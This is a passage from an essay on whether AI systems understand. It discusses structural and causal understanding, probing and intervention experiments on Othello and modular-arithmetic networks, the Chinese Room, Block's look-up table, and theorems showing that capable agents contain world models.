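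Somebody has to decide which changes should matter, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on our interests. James's objection to Spencer applies here too. If the task were to guess where a photograph was taken, the ground would be the relevant feature and the animal might be the distraction. But once we have stated the task, whether the system passes is a matter of fact.

### From Brahe to Gauss

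Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets and could estimate positions between his observations, but he had no principle from which to derive them. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so he could derive many positions from one simple shape. Isaac Newton then derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work gave a reason for the square. The influence of a point spreads evenly in all directions, and at distance *r* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*r*². At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong.

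At each step, someone derived what an earlier astronomer had simply accepted. This usually improved the predictions too, but Gauss's account predicts the same orbits as Newton's. If we judged theories only by how well they fit the planets' motions, we would rank the two equally.

Gauss's reasoning can be used to answer some what-if questions that Newton's formula alone cannot. For example, if space had only two dimensions, gravity's influence would spread around a circle. Doubling the distance would only double the circle's length, so the force would halve instead of falling to a quarter. As with the health officer who prevented measles, a correspondence account has to include what would happen in circumstances that never arise.

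### Structural and causal understanding

Freeborn focuses on what he calls structural understanding, in which a structure-preserving map links the model to the target. He distinguishes it from causal understanding, which also requires the model to correctly predict what would happen if someone intervened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(*p* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of *p* when we observe that *X* = *x*, while P(*p* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability of *p* when we set *X* to *x*.

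Observing a variable and setting it can give very different probabilities for the same event. Suppose air pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and a barometer's needle points to "low" on exactly those days. There is a storm on 15 of them and on 4 of the other 80. For someone who sees the needle point to "low", the probability of a storm is P(storm | needle = low) = 15/20 = 0.75. If they open the case and hold the needle at "low" every day, there will still be only 19 storms in 100 days, so P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.19.

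A system could learn the 0.75 perfectly and still recommend fixing the needle at "high" to prevent storms. It can avoid this mistake without ever having moved a needle, because it can calculate the 0.19 from observations if it also has the information that air pressure causes both the reading and the storms. The difference matters most for systems that act, like Dewey's man who can dig a ditch to keep his path from flooding.

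Freeborn leaves causal understanding for others to develop. By Grimm's standard, this is a large omission for subjects like the weather, where understanding why something happens means grasping its causes. Geometry has no causes to grasp, so it is a fairer test of structural understanding.

### Whether a network understands that a ring has a hole

Freeborn trained a small network on a torus, which is the surface of a ring-shaped doughnut. The middle of the dough lies at a distance *R* = 2 from the centre of the ring, and the dough has a radius of *r* = 0.7. For each point in space, the formula

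*F* = (*R* − √(*x*² + *y*²))² + *z*² − *r*²

gives a number that is negative inside the dough, positive outside it and zero on the surface. In the middle of the dough, at (2, 0, 0), *F* is −0.49. In the middle of the hole, at (0, 0, 0), it is 4 − 0.49 = 3.51.

The network takes the three coordinates of a point, passes them through two layers of 64 units and outputs its estimate of *F*. The two layers and the output layer have 256, 4,160 and 65 parameters, 4,481 in total. Freeborn trained the network on the value of *F* at each of the 262,144 points of a 64 × 64 × 64 grid. He gave it no information about holes. The trained network's function consists of flat pieces, but the surface on which its output is zero still has exactly one hole.

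To check this, Freeborn used a standard procedure. He covered the surface with small triangles, then took the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces. The result is always 2 for a closed surface with no hole (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6) and 0 for one with a single hole. He got 0. He concludes that the network has a structural understanding of the torus's single hole, even though it has no concept of a hole.

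But the network only outputs a number for each point. Something in the agent derives the hole only if the procedure with the triangles is part of the agent, and Freeborn gives two answers about whether it is. In one footnote he calls the procedure a tool of the human investigator and not part of the agent. In the next he says that the agent derives the hole by applying this procedure, which implies that it is part of the agent.

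If the procedure belongs to the investigator, the example fails Freeborn's own derivation condition. If it belongs to the agent, the agent meets the condition, but so would an agent without a network, because the procedure needs only the values of *F* on a grid. The training points are about 0.11 apart and the hole is 2.6 across, so running the procedure directly on the table of training values should also find one hole. The table would still fail the condition against memorisation, but the agent could derive the hole from it just as well as from the network.

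The network gives sensible values between the grid points and uses only one parameter for every 58 or so training values, so it is reasonable to say that it has a model of which points are inside the dough. But it seems wrong to say that it understands the hole, because it has no grasp of what the hole depends on. The hole would close if the dough became thick enough, and the network can't represent this possibility because *R* and *r* are not among its inputs.

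Zhang and colleagues imagine a driver, Bob, who can't explain or recognise safe driving but has an excellent record because he obeys the prompts of a safety system in his car. They would assess Bob with the system and without it, rather than settle whether it is part of him. Similarly, the network can report the hole with the triangle procedure but not without it. A better candidate for understanding would be a robot that used the network's output to decide whether it could pull a thread through an object. It would succeed with the ring and not try with a ball, and no investigator would have to find the hole for it.

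### Three tiers in language models

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look for understanding in much larger networks. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Its mechanism is a feature, which is usually a direction in the space of a layer's activity. For example, suppose a layer has two units, with activities 3 and 4. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) then has a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, while one with the direction (0.8, −0.6) has a strength of 0. Real layers have thousands of units and seem to hold even more features, which is possible because directions can overlap slightly.

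The best-known feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz use it to explain what evidence is needed to show what a feature represents. The feature is sensitive because it becomes active when the model receives pictures of the bridge or texts about it in many languages, whether they name the bridge or only describe it. A feature for famous landmarks would do this too, so Templeton and colleagues also checked whether it is specific. They found that it reaches its strongest activity only for this bridge, though similar bridges may activate it weakly.

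Like tree rings, a feature could be sensitive and specific without affecting anything. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model says. But ten times the normal maximum is far from ordinary operation, and a feature with strong effects in extreme conditions may do little the rest of the time. Another useful test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model gets worse at questions about this bridge but not about other bridges. Beckmann and Queloz mention evidence that the tool that finds such features, a second network called a sparse autoencoder, sometimes picks up statistical artefacts instead of features that the model really has.

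State-of-the-world understanding represents facts by connecting features. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature activates a feature for being in San Francisco through a learned connection. If there are 50 ways to refer to the bridge and 40 ways to ask where it is, a table of questions would need 2,000 entries. A model with features has to recognise 90 phrases but needs only one connection. The word table that linked "dogs" with "purr" could not reuse a connection in this way because its rows shared no information.

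The connection is still a stored fact, like Bob's phone number. Beckmann and Queloz call it understanding because it links two concepts, but by the ordinary standard it may only be knowledge. Their case is stronger when a model updates its representation as things change, for example by keeping track of the pieces during a board game.

Principled understanding is a grasp of the rule behind many facts. Its mechanism is a circuit, a group of parts that together carry out a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz count as principled understanding the case of a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, by treating them as rotations. They exclude a simple circuit that completes repeated phrases, because it explains no facts. In that circuit, an early part of the model marks each word with the word before it. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and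 "Michael" appears again later, another part finds the word marked "after Michael" and predicts "Jordan". This works equally well for random words.

Having such a circuit doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it. Researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of arguments, but other mechanisms in the same model respond to whether the statements are plausible. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at noticing and overriding it. So we can credit a model with understanding in a particular case only if we know that a good mechanism produced the answer.

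### The Chinese Room

All these proposals assume that the right organisation is enough for understanding. The philosopher John Searle (1980) denied this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to claims about programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds that it is burnt and storms out without paying. Most people, if asked, will say that he didn't eat it, though this isn't stated in the story, and the programs were meant to give the same answer.

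Searle imagines that he is alone in a room with a rulebook in English, and that people outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese. He can't read Chinese, but he uses the rulebook to look up which symbols to pass back in response to the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the stories. Since a computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, he concludes that running the program isn't enough for the computer to understand the stories either.

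According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Freeborn allows for this, since his agents can be made of many parts. He draws a comparison with a honeybee colony, in which each returning bee's dance shows the direction and distance of food. The colony combines these reports, though no single bee could do the geometry involved.

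Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because everything in the system is also in him.

This last step is doubtful. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program as a set of rules about meaningless symbols and carries it out in her head. She has no idea that she is playing a game, but the process may be searching three moves ahead for a way to save a bishop. The process can therefore have properties that she lacks, even though it takes place entirely inside her. Searle has shown only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which his opponents had already accepted.

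The systems reply is also incomplete, because it gives no reason to believe that the system understands. To judge that, we need to know what is in the rulebook. If it is Block's look-up table, the system fails Freeborn's condition against memorisation. The case that the system understands is much stronger if the rules make Searle record who ordered what and whether they ate it, and use this record to answer new questions.

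Searle would not accept this, since the record is just more symbols. He extends his objection to a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man running it by turning valves in a network of water pipes connected in the same way as the neurons, and thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. This objection rejects functional criteria altogether, because the pipes would share whatever organisation such a criterion could require. Searle believed that brains understand because of their biological powers, but he didn't identify those powers. His argument therefore rests mostly on how absurd it seems that pipes could understand Chinese, and it might seem just as absurd that cells could if we didn't already know that they do.

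Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what we need to explain machines. They argue that processing symbols according to rules accounts for everything AI systems do, so there is no need to add that the systems understand. In their view, understanding also requires a kind of intuition that doesn't consist of following rules.

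It is sensible not to ascribe more to a machine than its behaviour requires. But a purely chemical description of a person's brain wouldn't mention understanding either, and that wouldn't show that the person understands nothing. Describing what a state represents may still be more useful. Someone who knows that a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge can predict that it will respond to a new photograph of the bridge, which they couldn't see at a glance from a list of the network's parameters.

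### Conscious grasp

Some philosophers think that at least one kind of understanding involves experience. In *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, McSweeney discusses what she calls phenomenal understanding, or grasping. Her example is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black and white laboratory. When Mary leaves and sees a red rose, she grasps what it is for a rose to be red in a way she didn't before, even if she learns no new fact.

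Tests can detect part of this change, because Mary can now recognise red things by sight and remember what red looks like. Some philosophers think she has gained only such abilities. If she has also gained something else, no functional criterion can detect it, since it makes no difference to what her states do.

To say that all understanding requires such an experience is a much bigger step. *Explicating objectual understanding* treats grasping a theory as being able to use it, and the tests with the sealed tin fit this meaning of the word. People can also feel they understand something without having the abilities. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to write down how they work, and afterwards rated their understanding lower.

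## Whether successful adjustment can prove an internal model

If people can feel that they understand something without having the abilities, it may seem safer to judge them, and machines, by what they can do. But there is a simple argument that success is never enough:

- Any finite record of success could have come from a look-up table.
- A look-up table understands nothing.
- So no finite record of success proves understanding.

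The best-known example behind this argument is Block's conversation table, which has a sensible reply to everything a judge could type within the hour. A machine with a perfect record might still fail the next question, but the table would not fail any within that hour. Block uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to defend a stronger claim, that even the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks is not the same as intelligence.

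Block words this view in terms of capacity to avoid the usual counterexamples. An intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity to reply sensibly. An actor can fake pain, but it is hard to imagine anyone faking intelligence perfectly without being intelligent, which is what Block thinks the table does.

### Whether a table could understand

Block says the table lacks intelligence because it only echoes the intelligence of others. He compares it with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are in effect playing each other and he is sure to score one point out of two. Nobody who knew his method would take this score as evidence that he plays well. A judge could expose Jones by having him play a third grandmaster with nobody to copy, but could not expose the table by typing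 anything within the hour.

Block rejects the objection that every machine echoes its designers. A programmer wrote every joke in the table, but designers could instead give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems. Block argues that the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as our intelligence doesn't belong to our parents.

This explanation doesn't cover a table that nobody wrote. Block accepts that the right strings of text could arise by chance, and he would still deny that the resulting machine was intelligent, so he has to rely on how the machine works. He thinks it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles, but he admits that he can't say much more. He doesn't need to if he only wants to refute a definition. We can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips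 as alive without having a better one. But his argument helps little with systems more complicated than a table.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour is that the table has no replies left when the hour is over, while a person could carry on. Block answers this kind of objection by saying that people can't carry on for ever either, and nobody would pass a five-hundred-year test. We could set aside death and tiredness and ask how long a person's way of producing replies would work in ideal conditions, but then we would be considering inner processes again.

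### What the size of the table shows

In practice, no lookup table could be large enough to produce every record of success. Block discusses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A branching table needs only one reply to each remark, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but that number is still about 10⁷⁵⁰.

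Much simpler tasks have the same problem. Suppose a machine has to answer a yes-or-no question about a patient, given the answers to 300 others. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible sets of answers. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a complete table would need about 20 billion entries for every atom.

These numbers don't refute Block's argument against a definition, because the table only has to be conceivable for that argument to work. He even imagines a universe of infinitely divisible matter, in which the tapes could fit inside a head.

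But a finite record can still be excellent evidence about a machine in our universe. Even a table with one entry for every atom in the universe would hold the answer for only one possible patient in 20 billion. If an examiner makes up 100 patients at random, the table will almost certainly contain none of them, so a machine using the table would have to guess. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, it would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of getting all 100 answers right. A perfect score is therefore best explained by the machine not using a table, though the score doesn't logically prove it. The examiner must also keep the questions secret, because someone who knew them in advance could make a table with just 100 entries.

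A perfect score on such a test shows that the machine uses something much more compact than a list, but that something may be very simple. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the 300 answers are "yes". A switch that starts at "no" and flips at every "yes" will be right for all 2³⁰⁰ sets of answers, yet it stores only one bit and understands very little, if anything.

One could try to build compactness into the definition of intelligence. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as preventing an exponential explosion of search, so we might require a machine to produce its sensible replies through a process that prevents one. Block points out that anyone who adds this requirement accepts his main claim, because it makes intelligence depend on how a machine produces its replies. He also thinks the definition would count the wrong machines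 as intelligent. A computer could in principle predict your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and he doubts that it would be intelligent. His view is much less convincing here than with the table, since the calculation would include everything that happens in your brain.

### The good regulator theorem

Another way to infer an internal model from success is to prove that nothing could succeed without one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove this for regulators, devices that keep some other system under control. They write that engineers had until then regarded making a model as only one of many ways to design a regulator. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

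They measure success by entropy, which is low when outcomes are predictable. Suppose a house is cold on half of all mornings and mild on the rest. A regulator that turns the heating on every cold morning and leaves it off every mild one makes the house comfortable every day, so the entropy is 0. If the regulator heats the house on only half of the cold mornings, the house is chilly one day in four, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

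Conant and Ashby's proof depends on what happens when a regulator varies its response to the same state of the system. If the responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If they lead to the same outcome, varying them adds unnecessary complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, which they call a model.

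This is a much weaker conclusion than their title suggests. A thermostat has such a function, and it makes no predictions. The function can even be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest perfect regulator never acts. Its function contains no information about the weather, so it makes little sense to call it a model of the weather. The measure of success is also odd, since a heater that kept the house at the same unbearably hot temperature every day would also have an entropy of 0.

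In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield reconsiders the good regulator theorem in light of later work on information theory and nonlinear dynamics. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) strengthens the theorem by changing the problem. His regulator receives some information about the system, can keep only a summary of that information, and learns later which of many tasks it has to do. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best choice must preserve the probability of each state of the system, given the original information. So having to succeed at many different tasks seems to force a regulator to have a model.

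### Success in changed circumstances

Wentworth's regulator faces various tasks. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has one task but faces many changes in its environment.

The agent observes some features of its environment and makes a decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may intervene on any feature, for example by fixing its value or reversing it, or may choose at random between several such interventions. The agent finds out what kind of intervention it faces, but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best possible average.

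Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any of these interventions, its decisions almost always determine the full causal structure behind its payoff, including which features affect which others and with what probabilities, even for features the agent can't observe. If the agent has a little regret, we can recover an approximate structure, which may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove that, conversely, an agent with the right causal model can work out the best decision after any such intervention.

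The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In the barometer example, low air pressure leads to a storm with probability 0.75. Suppose a fisherman gets 1 if he sails in calm weather, 0 if he sails into a storm and 0.5 if he stays ashore. He should sail when the probability of a storm is below one half. Now we tell him that somebody will make the air pressure low with probability *q*, and will otherwise make the weather calm. The probability of a storm is then 0.75*q*, so he sails until *q* reaches 2/3. From this switching point, we can calculate that low pressure leads to a storm with probability 0.5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75.

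We can also test whether he treats the barometer's needle as a cause. This time somebody holds the needle at "low" with probability *q* and otherwise creates a storm. The needle has no effect on the weather, and storms normally occur on 19 days in 100, so the probability of a storm is 0.19*q* + (1 − *q*). The fisherman should start sailing when *q* rises above about 0.62, and the threshold should be the same if somebody holds the needle at "high" instead. A fisherman who had learned only that low readings go with storms would never sail in the "low" version, because he would always put the probability of a storm at 0.75 or more.

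The theorem has exceptions, which is why the decisions only "almost always" determine the causal structure. For example, a feature might affect how much the payoff varies but not its average, so it would not affect the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt show that such cases require exact coincidences among the probabilities and payoffs.

A larger limitation is that the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its payoff depends on. The fisherman meets this condition because sailing doesn't change the weather. A robot that moves objects changes its environment, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended to such cases.

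The agent also has to cope with a very wide range of interventions. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and have to judge their risks without trial and error. To do this well, the doctor would need to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But the theorem requires near-perfect decisions after interventions on every relevant feature, and no real doctor can manage that. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably has some causal information, but not the full structure.

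### Success at many goals

A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that do change their environment. The paper partly responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that robots could behave intelligently by reacting to it directly.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. In each state, each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A "world model" here means an estimate of these transition probabilities, which is narrower than common usage. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

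A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then eventually another, or a choice between several such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that we can then recover every transition probability *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

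√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 201 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. This limit gets smaller as the goals get deeper, even for a poor agent. If δ is 0.9 and *n* is 20,001, the error is at most about 0.014.

For example, suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.7, but we don't know this number. We give the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times and let it choose whether success means the door opening at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options. It can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the more probable one.

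| *k* | Probability of at most *k* openings | Probability of more than *k* openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

We ask the robot about each value of *k* in turn, and it switches at 7. A perfect robot would switch there only if the door opened with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Richens and colleagues' procedure subtracts a half from *k* and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

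An imperfect robot gives less precise information. If δ is 0.5, it may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, but not at 5, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85.

If we assume instead that the robot plans well by its own beliefs, the same questions will reveal those beliefs, even if they are false. A robot that wrongly expected the door to open nine times in ten would switch at 9, and we could then say that its model was wrong.

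The theorem doesn't apply to agents that succeed only at immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose a robot can push or kick a door, and both work equally well. If it only has to maximise the chance that the door opens next, either choice is right, whether that chance is 0.1 or 0.9. So an agent needs a predictive model only for goals with several steps. This usefully distinguishes simple control, as in a thermostat, from something more advanced, based only on what the agent can achieve.

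Even a good agent doesn't have to learn about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the allowed error at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least training to 0.031 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow, so the procedure seems to work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. But all the agents had built an explicit model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to exist, not that agents without an explicit model develop one.

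*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model of their environment.

An agent still needs less information to succeed at many goals than to succeed under many interventions. If the air pressure and the needle always change together, the agent could achieve every goal by predicting them as a pair. It wouldn't need to know which one moves the other until somebody moved the needle by hand.

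Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem might also explain how world models arose in nature, without special causes such as a complex social life. But the theorem shows only that animals with certain abilities must have a model, not why those abilities were worth having, so Sterelny could still be right that other organisms were the main reason.

### What a recovered model leaves open

These theorems don't exclude look-up tables. A table of the robot's best choices for every *k* from 0 to 10 has only 11 entries, and we can read the door's probability from the point where the entries change. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how an agent works inside, so a vast table with the right action for every situation and goal would also "contain a world model" in their sense. Either such a table has what understanding requires or, as seems much more plausible, understanding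 requires more than containing a model in this sense.

Brooks could give a similar reply. He argued that robots don't need an explicit model to consult, and the theorem shows only that an observer could calculate a model from what a robot would do. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

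The goals in the proof are also like bets. The robot has to get the odds right to choose well between "at most 6" and "more than 6", so it isn't very surprising that its choices reveal them. A robot's record of getting through doors and delivering parcels would reveal far less. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks could also be enough, but nobody has shown that ordinary tasks are.

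It is hard to tell whether any real system meets the assumptions. As Freeborn notes, the best AI models outperform people at some difficult tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so a single failure rate for all goals of a given depth describes them badly. No finite test could establish such a rate for every goal. The number of probabilities to recover can also be enormous, because it grows with the number of states, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. Even the random environment with 20 states has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. With 100 attempts per goal, an efficient search needs about 7 questions for each, or 14,000 in total.

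In a small environment, though, we could check the result without assuming that the agent is competent. If we calculated 2,000 probabilities from its choices and nearly all of them matched our own measurements, luck would not be a plausible explanation. A finite record can therefore be overwhelming evidence that an agent contains detailed information about its environment.

This information may not amount to understanding. The recovered model is a list of what follows what, like the word table for dogs and cats but with actions added. Someone could learn that a door opens seven times in ten without knowing why. To understand the door by Grimm's standard, they would need to grasp what its opening depends on, such as whether damp weather has swollen the wood. The causal structure in the 2024 theorem is more promising because it would include causes such as the damp.

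Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", but they put the word in inverted commas and use it to mean having learned a causal model. Understanding in this sense may not satisfy Freeborn's derivation condition, because we, rather than the agent, work out the model from the agent's choices.

To find out whether an agent uses a model, we could change something inside it. Suppose two robots behave identically, but one stores a separate choice for every goal, while the other calculates its choices from a stored number, 0.7. If we alter one of the first robot's stored choices, only its response to that goal will change. But if we replace the second robot's 0.7 with 0.4, it will switch at 4 instead of 7, and it may also start taking a longer route to avoid the door.

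## Experiments on trained networks

In a thought experiment, we can replace a number inside a robot and see which of its choices change. Researchers have done much the same to real networks. The best-known early experiment used the board game Othello.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal can depend on discs far from the last one played, some of which may have changed colour several times.

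In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After it was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it wasn't just recalling games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. The copy's top prediction was still hardly ever illegal in those games.

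Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a second, usually small, network trained to predict some condition from the first network's activity. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and the best were wrong about only 2% of squares. Freeborn points out that the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so the information came from training rather than from the network's architecture.

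A probe can miss information in a network if the experimenter chooses the wrong categories. The simplest kind of probe, which only adds up weighted activities, did badly on this network at first. Neel Nanda later found that it works well when it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, just as a scientist can infer past rainfall from tree rings even though the tree makes no use of that record.

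Li and colleagues therefore also changed the network's activity until the probe showed a different board, for example with one disc in the opposite colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The network made about 0.1 such errors per board, compared with about 2.7 when they hadn't changed its activity. The method worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which a memorised list of games can't explain.

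In 2024 another group complicated this result by finding that the network works out the state of the board using a large collection of separate rules. One rule might cover only the case in which a player plays A4 and traps a disc on B4, whereas a person who knows Othello applies a single rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite this finding and add their own evidence. They trained networks on Othello moves, then trained one further to output the whole board. The board it produced was often wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. For instance, changing a disc's colour may not affect where the next player can move. The network seems to have kept enough information about the board to find the legal moves, without reliably keeping the rest.

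The researchers also tested whether networks that had learned Othello would use the board in a new task. They labelled every possible board 0 or 1 at random and trained each network on a few labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give both games the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning Othello, while one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. Some older types of network scored higher after learning the game, with one rising from 0.23 to 0.63, but none came close to 1.

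Failing this test doesn't prove that the network never represented the board, because extra training changes the network. Li and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that their network used an internal representation of the board to choose moves. Together, the two studies suggest that such a network has an internal model but can't easily use it for other purposes. Sterelny would say that the representation is not fully decoupled, because it is tied to one kind of response.

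### From memorised sums to a general procedure

Nobody has described everything the Othello network does, because the game is so complicated. Researchers have come closer with networks trained on modular addition, the clock-like sums that Beckmann and Queloz gave as a case of principled understanding. On a clock with 113 numbers instead of 12, 110 + 5 gives 2, because 115 is 2 more than 113.

Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on some of the entries in tables of sums and similar operations, and tested them on the rest. In one run, the network got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the test entries. Most researchers would have stopped long before then, since the training score could hardly improve. Power and colleagues named this late jump in test accuracy "grokking".

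Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, so the sum wraps around without a separate step. On an ordinary clock, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

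With 113 numbers, neighbouring answers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so a single dial would hardly separate them. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is the number of times the dial goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 112. The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer. If *k* is 1, the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is almost as good. If *k* is 40, the neighbour is 127 degrees away and scores −0.61, although some other wrong answers then score well. Nanda and colleagues' network added up the scores from five values of *k*, and only the right answer does well on all five. When they removed these five from its calculations, it could no longer do the task.

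Because they knew what to look for, they could also watch the procedure form. It grew steadily while the test score was still poor. For a while the network contained both memorised answers and a partly formed general procedure, and the score jumped when the procedure was good enough and the memorised answers faded. A tester who looked only at the network's answers would have concluded that it was just memorising, and would have missed the general procedure it was developing.

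The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training. The memorised answers and the procedure both fit the training data, but the procedure does so with smaller parameters.

Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network, training it on 60% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network again learned the training sums quickly and the others much later. He then examined its scores for every sum and found that a few frequencies accounted for most of the pattern, as one would expect from a procedure like Nanda's. He regards this as an especially clear case of structural understanding, but adds that nothing suggests the network has a general grasp of arithmetic. The network cannot take numbers above 112 as input.

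### A city with impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gave reason to doubt that all networks behave like this one, and therefore that near-perfect performance is good evidence of a coherent internal model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the network had to predict the next turn. Nearly all the turns it proposed were possible, and it usually reached the destination.

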